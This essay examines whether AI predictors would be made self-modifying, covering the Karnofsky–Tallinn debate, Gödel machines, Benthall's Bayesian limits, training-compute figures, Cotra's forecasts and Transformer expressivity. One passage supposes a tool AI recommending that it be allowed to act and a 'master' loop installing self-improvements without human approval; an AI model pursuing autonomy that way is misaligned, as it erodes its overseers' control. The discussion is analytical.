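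This is right about detailed predictions. If you could predict every move a chess champion was about to make, you could play like a champion. But a weak player can still forecast that the champion will win, and someone who can't program can judge whether a program will be finished by March from the size of the job and the team's record. Karnofsky added that people can't predict exactly what an insect will do, although they are much smarter. Tallinn himself remarked that many good programmers, including him, are bad at predicting a world full of intelligent agents, so programming and prediction are different skills.

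AI researchers aren't good at foreseeing the effects of changes to AI systems either. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave experts pairs of research ideas and asked which had worked better in published tests. On 45 pairs, the majority view of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing on a larger set until the researchers trained it on 6,000 older pairs and let it look up earlier papers. It then got 64.4% on the experts' pairs and 77% on the full set of 1,585. It beat the experts by only 29 correct answers to 22, so the size of its lead is uncertain. The field has still advanced quickly because researchers try things and keep what works, and a predictor could improve itself the same way.

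Foresight would still save a lot of computation. As *TasteVal* (2026) points out, a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Recent models have some of this ability. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six leading models propose 415 small experiments, forecast which would succeed and rank them. The forecasts beat a base rate, but there was no clear evidence that running a model's top choice was better than running the one it had proposed first.

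Tallinn's list also leaves out a predictor that can judge any proposed change but can't find a good one among the vast number of possibilities. Later in June he agreed to assume a system that could do every intellectual task better than the best human teams, including programming itself. After that, the argument was about whether such a system would be used to work on its own code.

### What the owner would ask for

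Karnofsky doubted that even a very clever system could find changes it knew would improve its predictions in every domain. He also thought the system's owner would have more urgent requests. A predictor able to write a better general method could probably already design medicines or weapons, so an unscrupulous owner with a week's lead could gain control without rewriting any code. If the first plan wasn't good enough, the owner could run a loop in which the program modifies its prediction method, calculates a new plan, and stops once the plan is fast and certain enough.

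That loop is a limited form of self-modification. Karnofsky's argument is about what an owner needs, but an owner who stops at "good enough" may not have the best predictor for long. Tallinn expected rival owners to be under enormous pressure to improve theirs. He also pointed out that software teams are always short of good programmers and would be very unlikely to ignore one they had just built. Compilers, which turn human-readable code into machine instructions, already compile themselves. Karnofsky accepted that developers would ask an early system how to improve it and consider its suggestions, but he thought they were unlikely to let it act on its own in the world.

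On this point Tallinn's expectation has held up well. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI's researchers also use Sol throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments. Anthropic said in June 2026 that no AI system yet designs its own successor without human help. These examples show that owners do ask their systems to help make better ones, though training another model isn't self-modification as defined here.

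Tallinn was less convincing about the odds. He took Karnofsky to believe that the first general AI would be a planner that only reports, *and* that it would have no side effects, *and* that nobody would use it to build an AI of another kind. He gave this less than a 10% chance simply because it had "too many ANDs". But the combined chance of three conditions is below 10% only if each has, on average, less than about a 46% chance given the ones before it, and the number of conditions doesn't show that their chances are that low.

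His argument about instability is stronger. A short "master" program could repeatedly query the predictor for improvements to its own code and install them. Karnofsky thought that no reasonable person would be tempted to do this, just as drivers don't connect Google Maps to the steering wheel. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* objects that most software already acts without human approval. It allocates a computer's memory, adjusts a car's fuel mix and trades shares within microseconds, because getting human advice would not be worth the effort. The predictor could even recommend that it be allowed to act. *Tools want to become agents* points out that an AI asked for the best plan using its owner's resources is itself one of those resources, perhaps the most effective one.

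These arguments are about how people will use a predictor. They give reasons to expect that someone will try self-modification, but the benefit depends on how much better the new methods are.

### Solving the cube in twenty moves

Yudkowsky uses the Rubik's Cube to argue against copying a single human prediction method, and it shows how large that benefit can be. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. In *God's Number is 20*, Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues (2010) proved that 20 moves are enough to solve any of them. The methods people can memorise typically take more than 40.

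A good desktop computer of the time could find solutions of 20 moves or fewer for about 3,900 random positions a second. Going through all the positions that way would have taken

4.3 × 10¹⁹ / 3,900 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁶ seconds,

or 350 million years. The researchers instead divided the positions into 2.2 billion sets. Turning a scrambled cube upside down doesn't make it harder to solve, and symmetries of this kind helped reduce the number of sets to 56 million. They then wrote a program that solved a whole set together, at about a billion positions a second. With these methods the same desktop computer would have needed 35 years, and Google's machines did the work in a few weeks. The better method was ten million times as fast on the same hardware.

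They also saved time by solving an easier problem. They already knew that one position needs 20 moves, so they only had to find a solution of 20 moves or fewer for every other position, rather than the shortest one. Finding the shortest solutions, even a set at a time, is about 500 times slower.

A fixed predictor could write and run such a program without modifying itself, as the researchers did. But their software sped up only the search, not their own thinking. In July 1981 the best proof showed that 52 moves were enough, and it took another 29 years and eleven improvements to get down to 20. A machine that could speed up its own research might have got there much sooner, but it would have to change itself or build a successor to gain that speed.

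The cube is also unusually easy to learn from, because anyone can check a solution by making the moves, whereas a new way of forecasting wars might take decades to check. Karnofsky made the same point about chess. A ten-million-fold gain on the cube is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a machine could improve its judgement of world affairs.

### Choosing what to learn and how

The essayist Gwern Branwen gives a more general reason to expect passive predictors to fall behind in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A passive system learns from the data its developers supply, using a design and training schedule they chose. An active system can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to work on a hard question, which examples to study next, what experiment to run and even how to design its own network.

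Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose a beam breaks at some load between 0 and 1,000 kilograms, and each test, on an identical beam, shows only whether a given load breaks it. Testing random loads would take on the order of a thousand beams to find the breaking point to within a kilogram. Someone who tests 500 first, and then 250 or 750 depending on the result, halves the range each time and needs only ten. Few real problems are this simple, but a predictor often has many examples of ordinary cases and very few of the ones it gets wrong, so choosing what to collect can still help.

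Gwern also offers a short proof that active systems are at least as good as passive ones. An active system can choose to only answer questions, so it can match a passive system where action is useless and beat it where action helps. The same reasoning applies to self-modification, since a system that can rewrite itself can also leave its code alone. But this works only if the system can tell when acting will help, and Gwern acknowledges that it needs enough data to learn this. Active systems are also harder to build and can need much more computation to train. Gwern expects their advantage to grow as computers and datasets get larger and tasks get harder.

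Most of these choices don't require self-modification. A network with a fixed architecture can direct its attention, control how long it computes and select particular data. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, kept a fixed architecture while it learned to predict human players' moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) reports a small experiment in which programs had to work out a hidden rule by asking questions. Partway through, different inputs became common. After the change, a program that revised its own way of choosing questions could be sure of the answer for 50% of inputs, averaged over the course of learning, compared with 9% for a program that kept its old list of questions. But a fixed rule that always picked the most useful question for the latest inputs did better than either,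 and used fewer resources than the self-revising program. In this experiment, the advantage came from adapting to the new inputs, which a good fixed rule could do.

### Rewriting only after a proof

A system that rewrites itself could also make itself worse. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a design that changes its code only after proving that the change will help. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on statements that refer to themselves inspired it. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a goal written as a score to maximise, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what its designers know about its surroundings. It then works as follows:

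1. While the problem-solving program runs, another part of the code searches through possible rewrites and proofs.
2. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now will lead to a higher expected score than leaving the code as it is.
3. When it finds one, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the part that searches for proofs.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. The proof must account for this, so any rewrite that passes is also better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms and the original goal.

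This design addresses the main weakness of fixed universal methods, which is the amount of computation they need. Schmidhuber notes that universal search, a fixed method that tries all possible programs, is typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times slower than the best program for the job, and can never shorten its own procedure. AIXItl also has a very long set-up phase. If the axioms imply that pressing a lever earns the highest possible reward, a Gödel machine that starts by running AIXItl could quickly prove that it should skip the set-up and press the lever.

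A Gödel machine can't make even a very useful change to itself unless it first proves that the change is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time for long proofs. Legg's result that nobody can prove the full power of very general predictors is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the machine only has to compare two versions of itself. It might easily prove that it should install a subroutine that gives the same answers in half the time. Proving that a new method will forecast elections better is much harder, because the proof needs axioms about how the world behaves.

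A system can't get past the limits of computability by rewriting itself either, but Lu's proof of this doesn't limit how much faster the system could become.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one could build a workable Gödel machine until powerful language models arrived, and newer systems such as the one in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) test their changes instead of proving that they help. Testing makes self-modification practical, but it brings back Karnofsky's worry that a change may pass the tests and still do harm in situations they don't cover.

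### Benthall's Bayesian argument

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that self-modification can do little for prediction because the important ingredients come from outside the system. The argument starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once the data D are in:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

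Suppose a valley floods either one year in two or one year in ten, and you give the higher rate a prior of 10%. It then floods two years running. The higher rate makes this 25% likely and the lower rate 1%, so the probability of the higher rate becomes

0.25 × 0.10 / (0.25 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 74%.

A faster computer would get this answer sooner, but the answer would still be 74%. A third flood would raise it to 93%, and starting from a prior of 50% would have made it 96%. Benthall therefore distinguishes four ways to predict better:

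| What improves | What rewriting the code can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | Bring an approximation closer to the exact formula | The exact answer |
| Speed | Find a quicker algorithm | The hardware |
| Prior | Nothing, because any reason to change it would have to come from data | The true prior |
| Data | Nothing by itself, because the system has to observe the world | None known |

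In the formula, rewriting can improve how the system calculates P(D | H) and P(D), but it can't supply D or justify a different P(H).

Benthall uses this to argue against a model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the resistance to improvement. If effort equals intelligence and resistance stays at 10, in arbitrary units, intelligence grows by a tenth of its current level per unit of time, which is exponential growth. If resistance is instead ten times intelligence, the system gains only 0.1 per unit of time, however intelligent it becomes. Benthall expects resistance to rise like this as better algorithms, faster hardware and fresh data get harder to find, though he says the argument isn't decisive.

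We can't conclude much from a limit unless we know how far away it is. No real system comes near an exact Bayesian calculation over every hypothesis worth considering. The cube researchers' ten-million-fold gain came entirely from the first two rows of the table. Even if improvement slows down as Benthall expects, a machine could still end up far ahead of people.

Benthall's treatment of the prior is also too strict for real systems. A network's layout and learning rule act as a prior because they determine which patterns it learns easily. Engineers improve them by testing alternatives on data they already have, and a machine could do the same. If Benthall counts this as learning from data, then much learning from data happens through changes to the design. His formula also doesn't cover where hypotheses come from. If a dam upstream causes the floods and neither hypothesis includes it, the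 system has to come up with a new hypothesis before it can assign it a probability.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, for any system with limited computing power, computation can add to what the data contain. In classical information theory, a fixed calculation can't create new information, but they consider this misleading for such systems. AlphaZero started from rules and a learning procedure that are both simple to describe, yet it ended up with a large network that plays better than any person. A player with unlimited computation could have worked out every good move from the rules at once, whereas AlphaZero had to learn them by playing.

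AlphaZero practised with the exact rules of its games, though. Nobody knows the exact rules of an economy, so a forecaster would have to practise in an approximate model and would learn any mistakes in it. AlphaZero's learning procedure also stayed the same throughout, so its success is evidence that computation and practice improve performance, not that self-modification does.

Benthall's argument is strongest where data are scarce and the calculation is easy. If a valley had flooded twice, a machine that spent a year redesigning itself would still need data on whether the valley flooded again.

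## How much computation trained systems have needed

The brain-based estimates were made when machines could do at most a small part of the mental work that people do. Language models now do a large part of it, so the computation they have needed offers a more direct test.

### Training the models

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, anyone can work out the training computation. It comes to about six FLOP per parameter for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took

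6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Most leading companies publish neither number, so Epoch AI estimates the computation from the chips a company used and how long it used them, or from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried the second method on models whose training computation it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

| Model | Training FLOP | Epoch AI's confidence | Multiple of the lifetime figure (10²⁴) |
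|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | 21 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High precision | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 150 |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision | 460 |

Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the most of any model for which Epoch AI has a figure. Training computation for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest runs of late 2026 took a few times 10²⁷ FLOP, though this is an extrapolation, not an estimate for any particular model.

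Grok 4's training took 500 times as much computation as a brain performs while growing up, but only a twentieth of the 10²⁸ FLOP that Cotra estimated after allowing for human engineering being less efficient. Even if earlier experiments took nine times as much computation as the final run, the total would be half of Cotra's figure. The evolution anchor, at 10⁴¹ FLOP, is 200 trillion times larger than Grok 4's run, so engineers have evidently not had to repeat anything like evolution's search to build today's systems. This comparison favors the machines, though, because they learned from text written by people whom evolution had already shaped.

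In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects that by the end of 2027 a single Microsoft site will be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. That is about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month, so the site could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, Cotra's figure, in a little over two months.

More training computation has not always produced a better model. OpenAI used to increase it about a hundredfold with each generation, which would have given GPT-5 about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor. Until 2024, companies typically spent about 100 times as much computation on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on later training, which shapes how it uses what it has learned. Researchers then found ways to teach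 models to reason at length during the later stage. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, the cost of pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while later training still costs $2 million.

Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but the newsletter Transformer reports in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

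### Running them

A language model uses about two FLOP per active parameter for each token. The active parameters are the ones that take part in processing that token, since developers divide many large models into sections and send each token through only a few. Leading companies rarely publish the number, but 10¹¹ to 10¹² is a reasonable range. At 100 tokens a second, one copy of the model needs between

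2 × 10¹¹ × 100 = 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

and 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Both figures are inside Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and they are 5 to 50 times lower than his central figure of 10¹⁵.

Some models may be larger than this. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd infers that Anthropic's Mythos is about five times larger because its price was about five times higher. At 100 tokens a second, a model with 5 × 10¹² active parameters would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's central figure. But that is far faster than anyone talks. At a speaking pace of about three tokens a second, a model in the original range would need less than the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range.

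Long reasoning increases the total computation a model performs, but not the amount per second. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would take about 17 minutes and use between 2 × 10¹⁶ and 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform that much computation in 20 to 200 seconds.

Many people now run several agents at once, each a copy of a model that works through a task by itself using tools such as a code editor. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at a time, and more than a tenth were running at least 16, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Sixteen copies would need between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, still roughly what one brain may use.

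The same report puts the agents' work at 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher every day. Writing 100 tokens a second throughout that time would take between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, not counting the files and test results that the agents read, which can contain many more tokens than they write. A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in an eight-hour day. A thousand agents would use more computation than most estimates for a single brain, but they should be compared with a large team.

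Byrnes's estimate that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would be enough for a first-rate scientific mind therefore looks reasonable if we consider only arithmetic. The memory requirement is much less favourable to him, because a model with 10¹² parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, about 40 times what his gaming card can hold. Any inactive parameters would take up more.

### What they can and can't do

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, the blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196*. A project like this can use many copies of Claude for a long time, so we can't work out how much computation the proof took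 from the rate for one copy.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and tracks the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with answers that can be checked.

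Models did worse on METR's tests of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real office tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

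OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers said that most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models had come from people.

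Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from figures like these that METR's benchmark badly overstates what models can do in practice. If a model could do half of all 27-hour tasks, we would expect it to do more than 35% of tasks a quarter as long. But METR's longest tasks have clear goals and checkable answers, while a researcher's task often depends on knowledge of the project that nobody has written down. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. Naam is probably right that the 27-hour figure doesn't apply to work in general, but it is still good evidence of what models can do when the goal is clear.

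Whether these systems are generally intelligent depends on the standard. Existing models qualify if one system only has to attempt most kinds of mental work that people can do at a desk, and do many of them well. By that standard, around 10²⁶ FLOP of training was enough, with perhaps 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run each copy. If a system has to match the best specialists in a difficult field, models qualify in mathematics but not in every field. They don't yet do the full range of human work, including the judgement expected of a good colleague, so the computation needed for that is still unknown.

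Closing the gap may not take much more computation. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success, works best when a computer can check the answer automatically. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take months to confirm. If this is the main obstacle, a larger training run of the same kind might not help much.

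### The falling cost of a given result

A successful training run shows that the amount of computation it used was enough to get that result. Less might also have been enough with a method nobody has tried, and developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. A failed run doesn't show that more computation is necessary, since the method may have been at fault.

The simplest way to measure this is to keep the target fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time has fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two, a 33-fold speed-up over 82 improvements. Part of the speed-up may come from keeping the chips busier rather than needing fewer FLOP.

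Nobody repeats the training of a leading model every year to see how much cheaper it has become, so estimates for large models rely on statistics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a single scale of capability and, in simplified form, fits the equation

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b.

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra computation, and b measures the quality of the method. Estimated from Meta's first Llama models, k is 0.18, and b rises by 0.30 a year. A year's progress in method therefore has the same effect as raising the natural logarithm of training FLOP by 0.30 / 0.18, or 1.67. Since e^1.67 is about 5, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of about 5 each year. The 95% interval for this factor is 2 to 10. Estimating k from Llama 2 instead gives a factor of 4, with an interval of 1 to 10, where 1 would mean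 no progress. The result is sensitive to k because, if extra computation adds less capability, better methods must explain more of the improvement.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that a single yearly rate of progress is misleading because the largest efficiency gains depend on how much computation is used. At 2023 levels of computation, it attributes 88% of the gains it reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the move to Transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

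Suppose a new design needs half as much computation as the old one in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its advantage doubles each time the run gets ten times larger. In a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the new design would need 1/128 as much computation as the old one. A company with a large data centre would see far more progress than a university laboratory. Some of the apparent progress would come from using the same design in larger runs.

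*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that progress may depend on scale but lacks the data to test this, so it assumes progress is independent of scale. The speedrun shows that large gains are possible at a small scale, but its volunteers spent all their effort on one narrow target. The dispute affects how far we can extrapolate. If the computation needed to train a model as good as Grok 4 fell threefold each year, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the raw figure for a human upbringing, in less than six years. If the best methods work well only in very large runs, reaching that figure could take much longer.

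Reasoning training also reduces total computation by less than it appears to, because a model that reasons at length uses more computation for each answer. The total is still lower for someone who asks it a few questions, but it may not be for a company that answers billions.

Recent progress may be much faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the capabilities of the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, according to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra reasons that if better methods caused the whole speed-up, they must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If better methods had been cutting the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year, they would now be cutting it by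 a factor of 3^2.5 to 3³, or about 16 to 27.

Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

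### Cotra's forecast in hindsight

Cotra's 2020 report combined estimates of how much computation was needed with a forecast of how quickly it would become available. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares that forecast with actual growth. The report forecast that effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better methods, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. By Epoch AI's figures, it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, with physical computation contributing a factor of 3.6 and better methods a factor of 3.0.

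Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, although she left out growth in the length of training runs. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she expected to be 1.3 times a year. Small differences in a yearly rate compound over time. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude in effective compute, roughly the range the forecast covered, takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year and less than 12 years at 10.7 times a year.

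Cotra's main source was a 2020 study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They found that a 2019 network needed 44 times less training computation than AlexNet, a network from 2012, to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can aim more directly at a narrow, well-defined target like image recognition. This was reasonable, but the difficulty of the task turned out to matter more. By 2019 matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while the hardest tasks still left plenty of room for improvement. Later research found that the apparent rate of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

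She had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. But the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. In a later review, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, said this was partly because the model treated important rates as fixed numbers, so its range of dates didn't reflect how uncertain those rates were.

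The forecast for algorithmic progress seems to have mattered more than the choice of anchor. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, had a median date of 2043. When John Crox replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's, it gave 2030. Keeping only the anchor for a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the results of Cotra's original model.

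The long-horizon anchors' estimates also look too high now. They were based on the assumption that training computation rises in proportion to the horizon, so going from one-second tasks to 27-hour tasks would multiply it by about 100,000. Current models did most of their learning by predicting the next token, and reasoning training then added practice on longer problems with far less than 100,000 times the computation. But the 27-hour tasks have checkable answers, and the anchors may still be more accurate for work that takes years to judge.

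Cotra now thinks much earlier dates are possible. In her November 2026 article, she writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic is self-reinforcing, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. That extrapolation depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress, the quantity she most underestimated in 2020.

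## What frozen networks can compute and learn, and what self-modification has added

A large enough frozen network can in principle do anything that a self-modifying one can, given enough memory and steps. Real language models are more limited. They pass each token through a fixed number of layers, and they lose what they learn from a conversation when it ends.

### Why an immediate answer is shallow

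*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a Transformer as a stack of layers that all work in the same way. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention brings information from other tokens into each list, and a small calculation then updates each list separately. A layer can use the results of the layers below it but not its own. A model with 100 layers therefore takes about 100 steps in a row to produce the next token, whether the text so far contains ten words or ten thousand.

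A Transformer trains faster than an LSTM because a chip can update all the tokens within a layer at once, whereas an LSTM has to finish each token before it starts the next. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) shows how this parallelism limits what a Transformer can compute. It compares a Transformer with a circuit of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

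Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a Transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, as long as the number of digits in its calculations grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) proves a slightly stronger version. TC⁰ includes multiplication and sorting. It probably excludes many problems that an ordinary program solves quickly, such as checking whether a long list of if-then rules contradicts itself, but nobody has proved this. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design that can be trained in parallel as well as the Transformer will have a similar limit.

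Tracking a series of swaps is a simple example. Five cups stand in a row with a different ball under each, and someone keeps swapping two of them:

| Swap | Balls from left to right |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Positions 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| Positions 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each cup moved isn't enough. Making the first two swaps in the opposite order would give the row C A B D E. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), complexity theorists widely believe that this problem, with five items, is outside TC⁰. If they are right, any Transformer that answers immediately will fail once the series of swaps is long enough.

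But "long enough" may be very long. A parallel machine can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. If each round needed only a layer or two, a large model would have enough layers for any series people are likely to give it. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their result concerns exact answers on sufficiently large inputs and doesn't rule out good performance on small ones. Training may still fail, however, to find the best method the layers allow.

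### Writing the steps down

The task is much easier for a model that writes out the row after each swap, because it needs only the previous row and the next swap to produce each new row. Each token it writes gives it another pass through all its layers, and it can read its earlier results in the text. The 2022 theorem doesn't cover this method, which is known as chain of thought.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the extra tokens add. Write *n* for the length of the input:

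| Tokens written before the answer | What a Transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Little more, as far as anyone knows |
| In proportion to *n* | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of *n* |

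The proof shows how to set a Transformer's weights so that the model imitates a simple computer, one step per token. It assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how the layers rescale their numbers. It doesn't show that training would find those weights, and real models can only take in a limited amount of text at once.

The other drawback is cost. Writing five letters after each of 1,000 swaps takes about 5,000 tokens. For a model with 10¹¹ active parameters, that is

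2 × 10¹¹ × 5,000 = 10¹⁵ FLOP,

as much as a brain performs in a second by Carlsmith's central estimate. A short program could track the swaps in a few thousand operations. A model that can write and run that program saves nearly all the computation.

A network can also pass the numbers through the same layers repeatedly without writing any text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that, in the same number of rounds, such looped Transformers can do any deterministic calculation that chain of thought can, and sometimes more. Designers can therefore make up for limited depth by running a predictor for longer, without having it rewrite itself.

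### Learning from the input

A frozen model can learn from examples in its input. If a user invents a code and gives ten words with their coded versions, a good model can often encode an eleventh. The examples remain in the input, and attention lets the model use them each time it produces a token.

Ordinary training can produce this ability. Suppose engineers train a network to predict tosses of thousands of different coins, with every possible bias equally common. No fixed answer suits all the coins, so the way to get the lowest log loss is to count the heads so far. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, the best forecast of another head is

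(8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 75%.

If the engineers then freeze the weights and toss a new coin, the network can still raise its predicted chance of heads from 50% to 75% as heads come up, because its weights contain the method of counting and the counts come from the input.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea from coins to computer programs. The Google DeepMind team wanted a network to approximate Solomonoff induction, the universal rule that weighs every program that fits the data. They generated random programs in a very simple language, ran each for a limited time, and trained LSTMs and Transformers to predict the output. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so they changed how they picked programs, which produced 137 times as many interesting ones. They proved that the method is still universal with this change. With unlimited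 data, and a network able to represent and learn the answer, the predictions would converge on a version of Solomonoff's rule, though the team calls those assumptions about the network unrealistic.

The team could not easily tell how close a network came to the best prediction for random programs, so it also trained networks on sequences for which the best method is known. The chance of each symbol in these sequences depends on a varying number of earlier symbols. On 6,000 new sequences of 256 symbols, the largest LSTM and the largest Transformer did as well as the best possible predictor. The LSTMs also predicted well on sequences four times as long, but the Transformers did not. Frozen weights can therefore contain a learning method that is close to perfect for one family of problems, but the method may fail outside the conditions of its training.

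The evidence for random programs is weaker. Larger networks predicted the programs' output better, and large Transformers trained on that output could apply what they had learned to other kinds of sequence. This suggests they had learned some general patterns, but doesn't show that they were close to Solomonoff's rule. A follow-up, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), studies how robust such networks are.

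### A text model that compresses pictures

Language models did not train on random programs, but they also seem to have learned general methods of prediction. One way to test this is to use them for compression. A good compressor gives shorter codes to symbols that its predictor rates as more probable. With the best possible code, a symbol with a predicted probability of *p* takes −log₂(*p*) bits, so a symbol with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about ten. The size of the compressed file is therefore the predictor's total log loss, measured in bits.

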